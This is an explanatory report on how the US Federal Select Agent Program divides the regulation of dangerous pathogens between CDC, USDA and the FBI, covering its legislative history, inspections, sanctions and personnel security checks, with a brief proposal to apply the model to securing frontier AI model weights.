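# The division of work between health agencies and the FBI in the Federal Select Agent Program, and its use as a model for AI developers

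## How the programme began and which agency does what

The United States government uses the Federal Select Agent Program to control who may hold *select agents*, which are pathogens and toxins that it judges able to pose a severe threat to human, animal or plant health. The federal lists of select agents include the bacterium that causes anthrax, the smallpox virus, foot-and-mouth disease virus and ricin, a poison from castor beans. According to the program's *About Us* page, the lists contain 63 agents, and 230 institutions were registered in 2024.

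Three federal agencies share the work with the laboratories. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the public health agency within the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), regulates agents that cause disease in humans. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) regulates those that attack animals and plants, and both regulate agents that threaten both people and animals. CDC and USDA also register and inspect laboratories. Each laboratory decides which people need access to the agents. The FBI checks those people's records and reports the result to CDC or USDA, which then approves or refuses access. The laboratory must keep out anyone who has not been approved.

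| Task | CDC | USDA | FBI | The laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing agents | Human pathogens and toxins | Animal and plant pathogens | – | – |
| Registering laboratories | 84% of them | The rest | Checks private owners and the official in charge | Applies |
| Inspecting | Leads or follows, depending on the agents held | Leads or follows, depending on the agents held | – | Corrects the faults that inspectors find |
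| Checking records | Gives each applicant an identifying number | Gives each applicant an identifying number | Searches databases and compares fingerprints | Puts forward the names |
| Deciding on access | Approves or refuses | Approves or refuses | Supplies the result of its check | Admits only approved people |

A *registered entity* is a laboratory, university, company or agency that CDC or USDA has approved to possess, use or transfer select agents. Its *Responsible Official* is the person there who answers to the government for its compliance. The FBI's check, formally called a *security risk assessment*, compares a person or organisation with criminal, immigration, terrorism and other records. *Security Risk Assessments for Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents*, a 2008 briefing by CDC and FBI officials (Weyant and Snyder), says that CDC or USDA, not the FBI, tells the laboratory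 whether a person has passed.

### How the rules grew, 1995 to 2002

Congress set up this division of work through three laws passed over six years, each of which closed a gap that an earlier event had exposed.

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, of Lancaster, Ohio, ordered three vials of freeze-dried *Yersinia pestis*, the plague bacterium, from the American Type Culture Collection, a supplier of microbes to laboratories. Harris had some training in microbiology and ties to the Aryan Nations, a white supremacist group. The supplier told him he needed an established laboratory to open an account. He faxed false details on a forged letterhead, with his home as the laboratory's address, and the supplier shipped the vials four days after he phoned in the order. The fullest account is in *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015). Stephen Morse was a CDC scientist who co-chaired the federal committee that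 dealt with the aftermath.

When Harris called to complain that the parcel had not come, he let slip details of his planned experiments, and the supplier's staff became suspicious enough to call CDC. CDC spoke to Harris and learned that his laboratory was in his house. It told the state health department, which told the local health department, which told the police. They found the vials, unopened, in the glove compartment of his car. The order had cost $300, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Man Arrested in Probe of Illegal Shipment of Plague Bacteria*, and the food-testing company where Harris worked fired him for using its certification without permission.

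No law at the time stopped Harris or anyone else from possessing plague bacteria, so prosecutors could only charge him over the lie he told to get them. According to Morse, he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud, though the programme's own history lists a conviction for mail and wire fraud.

Soon afterwards, the National Security Council started a review, which found federal rules on who could hold dangerous plant and animal pathogens but no equivalent rules for those that infect humans. HHS convened a committee of about a dozen agencies, including the FBI and USDA, and Congress wrote the committee's framework into Section 511 of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996. The Act required HHS to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer between laboratories, and HHS gave the job to CDC. From April 1997, anyone who shipped or received a listed agent had to register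 with CDC and meet the standards in the biosafety manual that CDC publishes with the National Institutes of Health.

The Act's weakness was that it covered only transfers. *Homeland Security* (2002), a letter from the General Accounting Office, the investigative arm of Congress, noted that the Act did not apply to a laboratory that possessed select agents without sending or receiving any. A university with a freezer full of anthrax cultures from the 1980s did not have to notify CDC, and neither did someone who grew a pathogen from a natural source at home.

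Congress knew this well before 2001. Harris had helped to keep attention on the subject in 1998, when the FBI thought he was carrying deadly anthrax in Las Vegas. The material turned out to be harmless vaccine, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Community Infected by Germ-Warfare Fears* (1998). In May 1999 a House subcommittee held a hearing on the state of the law, published as the House Committee on Commerce's *The Threat of Bioterrorism in America* (1999). The subcommittee's chairman, Fred Upton, pointed out that only about 120 facilities had registered, while officials had expected 200 to 300 before the rule, and he suspected that many were ignoring the rule. He argued that a rule about transfers is hard to enforce because an agency more or less has to catch the offender in the act of sending or receiving.

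Robert Burnham, who ran the FBI's domestic terrorism section, described several cases. In one, officers found ricin in a man's basement after he shot his stepson. Prosecutors struggled to prove that he meant the ricin as a weapon, and he pleaded guilty only after they charged him over a different poison, which he had loaded into a spray bottle. In another, Canadian customs officers found a man with guns, $98,000 in cash and a container of ricin, but possessing ricin broke no federal law. Burnham said that Harris's conduct would now count as a misdemeanour under CDC's transfer rule, which was the only difference the 1996 law would have made to his case.

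The Clinton administration told the same hearing that it would propose new crimes, including unregistered possession of select agents, possession of biological agents without a peaceful purpose, and possession by certain restricted individuals. Versions of these ideas became law in 2001 and 2002, after the anthrax letters made legislation urgent.

In the autumn of 2001 someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail. Twenty-two people contracted the disease and five died. The FBI asked CDC for a list of all laboratories that held the bacterium, especially those with the Ames strain, which scientists had identified in every human case. CDC's list was "probably incomplete", Morse writes, because only laboratories that had sent or received the agent since April 1997 had needed to register. The gaps mattered because GAO reported concern that the spores had come from a federal or other domestic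 laboratory. If so, the attack was a case of either poor physical security or *insider threat*, the risk that a person with authorised access steals or misuses material. In both cases investigators needed to know who had the bacterium, and the government had never required every laboratory that held it to report it. "Nobody knows how many labs actually have them," Senator Dianne Feinstein told a hearing in November 2001, printed as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Germs, Toxins and Terror* (2002).

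By then the first of two new laws was in force. President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, and its Section 817 made two changes to the criminal code:

- It became a crime, with a maximum of ten years in prison, for anyone to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that research, protection or some other peaceful purpose did not reasonably justify. Congress exempted agents in their natural setting, so that a homeowner with a plague-infected rodent in the garden was not a criminal.
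- A new section, 18 U.S.C. 175b, created the *restricted person*: someone whom federal law bars from possessing select agents, for example because of a felony conviction. A restricted person commits an offence by having the agent at all, whatever the purpose.

Section 817 would have caught Harris, or at least required him to explain himself. But the prohibition came with no register of laboratories and no procedure for checking whether a given microbiologist was a restricted person. Eleven days after the signing, Feinstein complained that prosecutors still had to show why somebody should not have a deadly pathogen.

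President Bush signed the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act on 12 June 2002. According to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* (Pillai, Fruetel and colleagues, 2022), the 2001 law restricted who could have access to the agents, and the 2002 law created safeguards and security measures for them. The 2002 Act extended registration from transfer to possession and use, and gave HHS the power to inspect. It required USDA as well as HHS to issue regulations, which brought animal and plant agents into the same scheme. Laboratories had to limit access to people with a legitimate need, and to send those people's names and identifying details to both HHS and the Attorney General, who heads the Justice Department and so oversees the FBI. The Act also let the government deny access to people who were not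 restricted persons but whom a federal agency reasonably suspected of, for instance, involvement in terrorism.

It also ordered a national database. GAO's letter cites the conference report, in which the House and Senate explained their final text, for the database's purpose. The database was meant to distinguish between strains of the same agent so that health and police officials could trace a pathogen used in an attack back to its source. This filing requirement addressed the question the FBI had left unanswered in 2001. Programme staff at CDC expected their responsibilities to grow as much as tenfold, but the number of registered facilities grew only from 123 in May 1999 to a little over 400 at the end of 2012.

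The list and CDC's part in the programme date from 1996, and the ban on restricted persons dates from 2001. Nearly everything else in the table above is based on the 2002 Act, including the FBI's check. CDC told applicants in 2004 that this Act made the Attorney General responsible for security risk assessments. Under the regulations, the Attorney General's result goes to HHS, where the head of CDC's select agent division grants or denies access.

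In 2010 President Obama ordered a review to rank the agents by risk. In 2012 a change to the regulations created a subset called *Tier 1 agents*, which the government judges to carry the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. Extra security rules apply to them. In addition to the FBI's check, people who work with Tier 1 agents undergo a *suitability assessment*, in which their employer reviews their reliability before and during access.

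### Why the laboratories and the people went to different departments

The record is thinner on why Congress divided the work this way, so some of this explanation is inference. The hearings show what worried members of Congress, but they contain no clear argument for the division.

CDC did not seek the work. In a statement to the House Committee on Commerce in 1999, Henry Waxman of California warned that inspection and enforcement would clash with the agency's mission of tracking and preventing disease, and would damage its cooperation with researchers. "CDC personnel do not, by and large, carry a badge to work," he wrote. Bart Stupak of Michigan said that the transfer rule was the first regulation CDC had ever issued, and that someone had cut the agency's objections to a bigger role from its testimony the day before. In the testimony, Stephen Ostroff of CDC still acknowledged that the rule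 had strained relations with some of the scientists the agency worked with. Stupak raised the possibility of a new agency and mentioned proposals for a scheme like that of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian reactors. The Justice Department said that the administration had not yet decided who should keep a register of possession.

CDC got the job anyway, probably because it was already doing most of it. By 2001 it was responsible for the select agent list, the registration system and the biosafety manual on which registration depended. One witness told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2001) that CDC had a long history of biosafety oversight, and also backed a ban on select agents for people who cannot legally buy firearms. The eventual design was close to this combination. Specialists in containment are needed to judge whether a laboratory can safely contain Ebola, while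 checking whether an applicant has a felony conviction requires criminal records, many of which the FBI held.

Under Feinstein's similar proposal of November 2001, HHS would certify laboratories, and the researchers working in them would have to pass background checks, as school bus drivers and drivers of hazardous waste already did. She presented this as common sense and said little about who should run each part.

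Committee jurisdiction in Congress may also have contributed to the division of work between the agencies. Stupak reminded his colleagues in 1999 that their committee had authority over laboratories, while crime belonged to the Judiciary Committee. The two laws follow that boundary, with the ban on restricted persons in the criminal code and the register in a public health statute. This does not prove that committee boundaries caused the split, but they fit the facts about as well as the agencies' expertise does.

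At the 1999 hearing, before this arrangement existed, Representative Gene Green of Texas asked who would run background checks. He also observed that such checks could miss people, because many who handle these agents have no criminal record until they misuse them.

The division of work was still in doubt after Congress enacted it. By July 2002, less than a month after signing the Bioterrorism Act, President Bush was asking Congress to move CDC's part of the programme into the new Department of Homeland Security. Heinrich (2002), testifying for GAO in *Homeland Security*, called the transfer appropriate because the programme's mission was security. CDC still runs its part of the programme. A health agency's control of the laboratories was therefore one of several workable choices.

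Governments now face a comparable choice over artificial intelligence. A *frontier AI developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such a model may have a *hazardous capability*, meaning it could give serious help with, for example, a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, would then need guarding, because anyone who copies them can run the model. The question is whether the 2002 division of work would suit these companies. A technical agency would decide which models are dangerous enough to control and would inspect the companies that hold them, while the FBI would check the people who can access the weights.

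## How CDC and USDA list agents, register laboratories and inspect them

CDC and USDA decide which pathogens and toxins the rules cover, which laboratories may hold them, and what happens to a laboratory that breaks the rules. CDC does this through its Division of Regulatory Science and Compliance, and USDA through a division of its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). CDC and APHIS also run high-containment laboratories, so each belongs to the group it regulates.

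### Which agents go on the lists

The law tells HHS to weigh four things when it considers an agent that infects people:

- the effect of exposure on human health
- how contagious the agent is and how it reaches people
- whether drugs and vaccines exist against the illness, and how well they work
- any other criteria the Secretary of HHS considers appropriate, including the needs of children and other vulnerable groups

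USDA has a parallel set of criteria for animals and plants. It must also consider the production and marketability of farm products, so it can list a disease largely for the economic damage an outbreak would do. *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), a review of the programme by Congress's investigative arm, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), includes both sets. Neither has a score or threshold above which an agent must be listed. Each department uses its own judgement, with advice from an interagency technical committee.

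HHS and USDA must review and republish their lists at least every two years. USDA most recently revised its list in APHIS's *Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service December 17, 2024* (2024), a rule, and changes to the lists took effect on 16 January 2025. The Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024 includes the older list, which has 68 entries if each virus and bacterium is counted separately. The program's *Working to Keep Laboratories Safe and Secure* (2025) gives 63, so the revision appears to have shortened the list by five.

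The programme does not regulate unlisted pathogens, such as West Nile virus, however strict the precautions laboratories must take with them. Canada instead regulates every pathogen that requires precautions equivalent to level 2 or above on the four-level US biosafety scale. Canadian officials told GAO that this covers thousands of pathogens.

An organism's name is also only a rough guide to its danger, because scientists can make a strain weaker or stronger. The regulations account for both. A laboratory can ask the programme to exclude a weakened strain or a less potent toxin from the rules. If the programme agrees, it publishes the exclusion so that other laboratories can use it too. USDA received one such request in 2024, for a strain of African swine fever virus, and refused it.

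Laboratories need advance permission for *restricted experiments*. These include making an agent resistant to a drug when that could make the disease harder to control, and combining the virus behind the 2003 SARS outbreak with the one that causes COVID-19. In 2024 the programme received and approved two requests, both to make botulinum toxin by genetic engineering.

### Registering a laboratory

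CDC and USDA both regulate some agents, such as the anthrax bacterium and Nipah virus, which the programme calls *overlap agents*. A laboratory that wants only human agents registers with CDC, and one that wants only animal or plant agents registers with USDA. A laboratory that wants overlap agents, or a mixture of CDC's agents and USDA's, can choose either agency as its lead. The lead agency then handles all matters with the laboratory and coordinates with the other agency.

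At the end of 2024, CDC was the lead agency for 193 registered entities and USDA for 37. Fifty of these 230 entities held at least one agent that only the other agency regulates, so both agencies oversaw them.

Every applicant fills in the same document, APHIS/CDC Form 1. It describes the premises, lists the agents, names everyone who will have access, and explains what work they will do and in which rooms. The laboratory must also write several plans:

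- a security plan that protects each agent against unauthorised access, theft, loss and release
- a biosafety plan that suits the risk of the agent in its intended use
- an incident response plan for emergencies

It must train everyone who has access and keep records of the training and of its work with the agents.

Laboratories write these plans themselves. USDA officials told GAO that the programme avoids prescribing biosafety methods so that each laboratory can use whatever works best in its own building.

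Inspectors visit to check that the laboratory matches its paperwork, and a successful applicant receives a certificate that lasts up to three years. The certificate covers particular agents, rooms and projects, so laboratories often have to amend it. CDC and USDA approved 960 amendments in 2024, and more than half changed the description of a project already under way.

Approval of a new laboratory can take years. The programme had 15 applications in 2024, 12 of them from earlier years, including two from 2019. It approved seven, including one from 2019, and the other 2019 applicant withdrew. The annual report gives no reasons for the delays. Applicants may have caused some of them, for instance if a building was not ready to inspect.

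The details go into the national database that the 2002 Act required. The programme also uses it to contact laboratories before a hurricane or other disaster, so they can secure their agents.

The number of registered entities fell from over 400 at the end of 2012 to 276 in December 2016 and 230 at the end of 2024. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 entities gave up their registrations. All three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents, but the annual report does not break down the reasons for earlier years. Universities hold 36% of registrations, state and local governments 29%, companies 17%, federal agencies 13% and private non-profit organizations 5%.

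### Transfers and incident reports

A laboratory must be registered for a select agent and have the transfer approved before anyone ships the agent to it. The programme approved 231 transfers in 2024. In 75 of them the sender was not registered, either because the material came from abroad or because a laboratory had found the agent in a sample it was testing.

A hospital that tests a sick patient's blood may find *Brucella* or the plague bacterium. It must notify the programme, and then it can register, send the sample to a registered laboratory or destroy it. This exemption from mandatory registration lets ordinary hospitals keep diagnosing rare infections. CDC and USDA received 1,484 reports of agents identified in diagnostic work in 2024.

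Laboratories use APHIS/CDC Form 3 to report thefts, losses and releases. A *theft* is the unauthorised taking of an agent, and a *loss* is a failure to account for one. A *release* means that an agent has escaped its primary containment or exposed a worker, for example through a needlestick or an animal bite. All laboratories, including unregistered ones, must report these incidents immediately, and they must report a missing vial even if they later find it. The programme passes reports of losses to the FBI and reviews each release to judge whether anyone was exposed. In 2024, laboratories reported nine losses, 273 releases and no thefts.

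### What inspectors do

CDC and USDA carried out 196 inspections in 2024: 119 by CDC alone, 24 by USDA alone, and 53 together. They inspect every laboratory before it first registers and each time it renews. Between renewals, they make at least one *verification inspection*, which focuses on earlier faults and the areas most likely to cause trouble. The programme decided in February 2017 to make all verification inspections unannounced. It aims to visit laboratories at biosafety level 4, the highest, every year. Inspectors also visit after an incident or when a laboratory asks to add space.

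Two inspectors might spend two days at a small laboratory, while a large complex can take ten inspectors up to two weeks. Inspectors work through checklists based on the regulations and federal biosafety guidance. They read plans and training records, interview staff, examine the rooms and check vials against the inventory.

Most of the 18 laboratories that GAO interviewed thought the inspections were thorough and fair, but GAO did not claim that this small group was typical. Some objected to the time inspectors spent on tasks such as checking that a "Rob" in one record matched a "Robert" in another. Specialists at a meeting that GAO convened thought inspectors spent too long counting vials, because a thief could take a little from one vial and grow more without changing the count.

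Several specialists complained more broadly that Congress had created the programme in response to terrorism and its inspections emphasised security, while the recent high-profile failures concerned safety. USDA officials replied that Congress had given the programme a security mandate. They added that inspectors can easily check whether a door has a lock, but find it much harder to judge whether scientists carry out a procedure safely. The programme holds laboratories responsible for verifying their own procedures.

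Inspectors rarely find anything they consider urgent. For a violation that poses an immediate threat, the programme sends the laboratory an *immediate action observation* within ten business days and the full report later. The Federal Select Agent Program's summary of inspection reports for 2025 records two of these, one from each agency. The count alone doesn't show whether laboratories are complying well or inspectors are looking for the wrong things.

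### Sanctions

CDC and USDA can respond to a violation in several ways.

| Sanction | Who acts | Effect | Use in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective action plan | The laboratory volunteers and the programme monitors it | Sets dates for correcting serious or repeated faults | 1 new plan |
| Suspension | CDC or USDA | Stops some or all of the work until the laboratory corrects the fault | None |
| Revocation | CDC or USDA | Ends the registration | None |
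| Civil penalty | The HHS inspector general or APHIS investigators | Fines of up to $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for a laboratory, per violation (2017 limits) | 1 referral |
| Criminal investigation | FBI | Can lead to up to five years in prison, a fine or both | 14 notifications |

A laboratory that declines a corrective action plan has 30 days to fix the problems before it risks suspension or revocation of its registration. The only referral for a possible fine in 2024 was for poor inventories and records. The 14 notifications to the FBI are not a count of suspected crimes, since most were about lost agents, usually because of faulty record-keeping, and one was about a suspected phishing email.

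The programme suspended or revoked ten registrations between 2003 and 2016, according to GAO. One of the ten belonged to a federal laboratory. Federal laboratories hold about 13% of registrations, so one in ten is close to their expected share and does not suggest that the programme treated them leniently.

By 2017 neither HHS nor USDA had ever fined a federal laboratory, although the 2002 Act allows it. The HHS inspector general had decided not to, partly because a fine would only move money within the government and partly because corrective action plans seemed more effective. USDA said it would consider a fine if it thought that would work better than other sanctions. In practice, universities and companies have more reason to fear a fine than federal laboratories do.

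### Anthrax at CDC and Dugway

Two failures with anthrax brought these weaknesses to public attention. Both involved *inactivation*, which means killing a pathogen while preserving the features that make it useful for research. A properly killed sample no longer counts as a select agent, so laboratories can send it to places with weaker protection and without the approval a live sample would need. These transfers are safe only if the inactivation worked.

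In June 2014 CDC discovered that one of its high-containment laboratories in Atlanta had sent anthrax samples to CDC laboratories with less protection. Staff had wrongly believed the bacteria were dead, and the mistake may have exposed dozens of workers. Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* reported that CDC stopped shipping high-hazard biological material on 11 July pending a review. The same month, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) found decades-old vials of smallpox in a Food and Drug Administration storage room. Both agencies, like CDC, are part of HHS.

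In May 2015 the Defense Department discovered a much larger failure, in which the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had accidentally shipped live anthrax to nearly 200 laboratories around the world over 12 years. The shipments did not infect anyone, according to agency documents that GAO reviewed.

GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) could not establish how many cases of incomplete inactivation occurred between 2003 and 2015. It recommended changing the reporting forms so that the programme could identify such cases. Some specialists told GAO that the programme's lack of attention to whether inactivation procedures worked may have contributed to the incidents. In January 2017 new regulations required laboratories to validate their inactivation methods.

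Neither CDC nor USDA runs Dugway, so a conflict of interest cannot easily explain why their programme missed Dugway's failures for 12 years. A more likely cause is that inspectors relied on laboratories to verify their own procedures. The CDC exposure raised a further problem, because the agency that enforces the rules had to deal with a failure in its own building.

### Whether CDC and USDA can regulate themselves

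In May 2015 members of a House committee asked GAO to review the programme after the series of incidents at federal laboratories, according to CIDRAP's *GAO calls for better oversight of high-containment labs*. GAO addressed its October 2017 report to a group that included Fred Upton, who had chaired the 1999 hearing on the old transfer rule.

GAO assessed the programme against five standards it had used for other industries where accidents are rare but severe: independence, the ability to carry out reviews, technical expertise, transparency and the power to enforce. It found shortcomings in all five. The independence standard called for a regulator to be structurally separate from the organisations it oversees, and the programme was not.

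CDC and USDA had already tried to make their inspectors more independent of their own laboratories. In 2003 CDC moved its part of the programme into an office that had no registered laboratories. USDA had changed its reporting lines since 2013, but its part of the programme was still in APHIS's Veterinary Services, which also had a complex of laboratories registered with CDC rather than USDA.

The agencies had also agreed to lead inspections of each other's laboratories. Under a 2012 memorandum, USDA would lead inspections at CDC, and a 2015 amendment gave CDC the lead for all laboratories that USDA owned. USDA still led at least three later inspections of laboratories it owned or operated, because officials had overlooked the amendment. When USDA led inspections at CDC, it sometimes relied on CDC inspectors, who knew more about human pathogens. This arrangement works only if each agency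 has enough expertise to judge the other's work without help.

The programme had referred various laboratories to the HHS inspector general over incomplete inactivation, but GAO found that it did not refer HHS laboratories for two such incidents in 2014. The programme lacked consistent criteria for referrals, and GAO found inconsistencies elsewhere, so this does not prove favouritism. But without criteria, outsiders could not tell whether a decision was fair. CDC agreed criteria with the inspector general in June 2017, and that September the programme issued guidance matching sanctions to the severity of a violation.

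Programme officials and many laboratories saw advantages in the existing structure. Inspectors could ask CDC and USDA scientists about unfamiliar equipment or techniques, and CDC's emergency office could respond quickly to incidents, as it did after the Dugway discovery. CDC had assessed its own risks and did not regard structural independence as a key concern. But the scientists who advised inspectors might work for a laboratory that the programme would later inspect, and officials said they tried to limit how much they relied on these scientists.

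GAO described other ways of organising the work. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress, responding to complaints about the conflict, created a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1974. In Great Britain, the Health and Safety Executive, an independent agency, inspects laboratories for safety and runs none of those it regulates. A counter-terrorism office uses police advisers to inspect a smaller group of laboratories for security. Security specialists therefore oversee the physical security of laboratories in Britain, while CDC and USDA do so in the United States, where the FBI mainly checks people.

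Britain and Canada have also each brought most oversight of human and animal pathogens into one agency. Laboratories in Britain said this made the system easier to deal with. American law requires CDC and USDA to divide this work, and GAO thought they managed the division poorly. They had no joint mission statement, strategic plan or workforce plan. One senior CDC official said the programme had always been in "reactive mode".

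### What changed after 2017

HHS and USDA accepted all 11 of GAO's recommendations, and GAO later closed them all as implemented. In December 2017 the programme adopted a procedure to check, before and after each inspection, that CDC leads inspections of APHIS laboratories and USDA leads inspections of CDC laboratories. In 2018 USDA put in writing that the head of its part of the programme reports to the office that runs APHIS. An outside review in March 2019 made eight recommendations on independence. By September 2020 the programme had acted on some of them and planned to have an independent board assess the risks regularly. The programme also began to schedule inspections based on each laboratory's size, agents and past violations.

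After these changes, CDC and USDA still run their own parts of the programme and still own laboratories that it regulates. The new procedure is also narrower than the 2015 amendment it was supposed to enforce, because it covers only APHIS's laboratories, not all of USDA's. It would not have stopped one of the three inspections that GAO criticised, which was at a laboratory of the Agricultural Research Service, another branch of USDA.

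The speed of inspection reporting is easier to measure, and it improved. In 2016 CDC took between 4 and 224 business days to send a laboratory its inspection report, and 27% of reports missed the 30-day target. Inspectors had heavy workloads and spent much of their time travelling. USDA had once asked a security specialist to inspect ventilation systems. From 2022 to 2024 both agencies sent every report on time.

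### Whether CDC's staff losses reached the inspectors

Inspections depend on a small number of specialists. CDC had 51 inspector positions in August 2017, seven of them vacant, and USDA had 11. A few departures could affect how often inspectors visit and how well they understand what they find. The whole programme cost about $26.5 million in the 2016 financial year, or roughly $96,000 for each laboratory it oversaw.

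CDC lost staff in 2025 and 2026, but it is unclear whether the cuts reached the division, because the programme's figures for 2025 do not include the number of inspectors. The timing of inspection reports offers some indirect evidence. The programme issued 164 reports in 2025, 88% of them on time. It blamed 19 of the 20 late reports on that autumn's lapse in government funding, which restricted its work for 43 days, and the other was one day late.

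The number of inspections also fell, though probably not by much more than the funding lapse would explain. Seven of the 164 reports covered inspections from 2024, and 12 inspections from December 2025 were still awaiting reports at the end of the year. If each inspection produces one report, the programme carried out about 169 inspections in 2025, 14% fewer than in 2024. The lapse took up 12% of the year. A collapse in inspection capacity during 2025 therefore seems unlikely. However, these figures would not show whether experienced inspectors had left and colleagues had taken on their visits, and they do not cover 2026.

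## How the FBI checks people, and who decides on access

CDC and USDA can judge a laboratory's rooms, plans and inventories themselves, but they depend on the FBI for information about the people who work there. Under the 2002 Act, now part of the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, the FBI reports whether a person falls into any of the categories Congress listed, and CDC or USDA decides whether to grant access.

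In practice, the FBI's finding often determines whether an applicant gets access. If the FBI reports a felony conviction, CDC must refuse access, however good the applicant's science. CDC and USDA can choose whether to grant access only in a smaller group of cases, most of which are based on suspicion.

The FBI checks everyone who will have access to select agents, as well as the Responsible Official and any deputy. It also checks the owners of private laboratories, but CDC guidance counts a partner, a director or someone with half the voting stock as an owner only if they also manage the work with select agents. The FBI checks the organisation too, unless it is a government body.

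### From the laboratory's request to CDC's answer

Suppose a Dutch microbiologist named Ingrid Vos joins an American university as a postdoctoral researcher. She will study *Brucella*, a bacterium that infects livestock and people. The university's lead agency is CDC.

Once the university has decided that Vos needs to handle the bacterium, its Responsible Official adds her to the registration through the programme's online system and requests a Department of Justice number for her, as the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* explains. The number is hers, so she keeps it if she changes jobs. In the programme's early days, CDC and USDA opened a new record whenever an applicant reapplied after changing job or name, and by March 2004 the FBI had found more than 1,300 duplicates.

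Vos now fills in form FD-961. She gives her name, birthplace and address, and answers questions about indictments, convictions, drug use, immigration status, mental health and any dishonourable discharge from the US military. In a 2004 notice, the FBI described the form as voluntary but warned that people who left out information might not get access. Vos returns the form to the Responsible Official at her new employer, who sees her answers when reviewing and signing it.

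The form and two fingerprint cards go directly to the FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group in Clarksburg, West Virginia. If the university sends the form to CDC by mistake, CDC returns it and Vos waits longer. Until August 2004, applicants mailed everything to CDC or USDA, which forwarded it to the FBI.

Small errors can hold up an application. Two of the group's analysts, Walker and Cassidy (2024), listed the common ones in a briefing, *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview*. Applicants forget to initial every page, leave out states where they have lived, or answer "unsure" to a question about their past without attaching court documents. Some give nicknames such as "Tinkerbell", when the FBI wants ones like "Bob" for Robert. The FBI also rejects a form if the applicant signed it more than 90 days earlier.

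An analyst then searches the databases, determines whether Vos fits any of the legal categories, and sends the result to CDC. CDC decides whether to grant her access and updates her status in the online system. If it denies access, it must notify both Vos and the university.

The Responsible Official can ask for a faster check by writing to the programme and showing good cause. The accepted reasons include a public health or agricultural emergency, national security, and a short visit by a prominent researcher, so an ordinary postdoc is unlikely to qualify. The programme answers in writing, and if it agrees, it can ask the FBI to speed up the check.

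### What the FBI searches

The analysts use fingerprints for some searches and names and personal details for others. Walker and Cassidy named more than a dozen sources, which include:

- the FBI's own fingerprint system, for criminal and civil records
- Defense Department and Homeland Security fingerprint and other biometric records, the latter for immigration and terrorism
- Canadian police and court records
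- the National Crime Information Center, a police database of warrants, which also gives access to the no-fly list
- a file of people whom the government has refused permission to buy firearms
- mental health records from the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Defense Department
- classified FBI databases, which cover investigations still under way

When the FBI's case files contain significant damaging information about someone, the analysts look further, according to Weyant and Snyder.

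The FBI keeps watching for new records after CDC approves Vos. Its fingerprint system automatically alerts the group if police arrest her. Because she was born abroad, the group also enrols her in a Homeland Security service that sends a notice when her fingerprints turn up there again. In July 2024 the FBI was monitoring 10,736 people in this way. An indictment for a serious crime makes someone a restricted person, but an arrest alone does not. CDC or USDA can withdraw approval at any time based on new information.

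Approval lasts at most three years. For most people it used to last five, the longest interval the 2002 Act allows, but the agencies chose a stricter limit. The online system reminds the Responsible Official four times, starting 180 days before the approval expires. Vos then sends the FBI a new form, usually without new fingerprints.

While her approval is valid, another registered laboratory can add her to its registration without a new check. But if her university has already ended her access, she may have to start again with a new form and new fingerprints.

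### People whom the agencies must refuse

The U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* sets out nine categories of restricted person. CDC and USDA must refuse access to anyone who:

- is under indictment for a crime that carries more than a year in prison
- has a conviction, in any court, for such a crime
- is a fugitive from justice
- unlawfully uses a controlled drug
- is in the United States illegally
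- has a formal ruling against them as "a mental defective", in the words of the law, or a past committal to a mental institution
- is a national of a country that the Secretary of State has designated as a repeated supporter of terrorism, unless they are a permanent US resident, or acts for such a country's government
- has a dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces
- belongs to a terrorist organisation, or acts for one or under its control

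Most of the list dates from 2001. In 2004, Congress added the last category and the clause about acting for a designated government. A restricted person who knowingly possesses a select agent can go to prison for up to ten years.

Several of these categories are broader than their purpose might suggest. Whether a conviction disqualifies someone depends on the sentence the crime could carry, so a person who received probation for a minor fraud many years ago may still fail. The law does not let CDC consider how old the offence is or whether it is related to violence. The psychiatric category has no exception for people who have recovered.

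Walker and Cassidy explained that people who have used marijuana within the past year can fail the check under the drug rule, even if they live in a state that permits it, because marijuana remains illegal under federal law.

A foreign researcher such as Vos must be in the United States with a valid visa before the FBI will process her application, so the university cannot have her cleared before she arrives. A work permit alone is not enough because it does not give the holder lawful immigration status. This affects people who are allowed to work while the government considers their immigration case. The nationality rule also depends on immigration status, so two researchers from the same designated country can receive opposite decisions if one has permanent residence and the other has a student visa.

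Rules like these are easy to apply consistently and leave little room for favouritism or prejudice, but they also exclude some people who pose no danger. Congress accepted this when it made refusal automatic, and neither the FBI analyst nor the CDC official can make an exception.

### Refusals that CDC and USDA can choose to make

The law treats suspicion differently. The FBI must report an applicant if any federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects that person of:

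- committing a federal crime of terrorism
- knowing involvement with an organisation that engages in terrorism or intentional violent crime
- being an agent of a foreign power

For a suspect, the Secretary of HHS decides whether to limit or deny access after consulting the Attorney General. Under the Code of Federal Regulations section *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, approval "will be denied or revoked" for a restricted person, but "may be denied, limited, or revoked" for a suspect.

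The regulation also lets the agencies refuse anyone when this is necessary to protect public health and safety, or, in USDA's case, to protect animals, plants and their products. This power does not depend on an FBI finding, so CDC could in principle use it against someone who has a clean record but behaves dangerously in the laboratory.

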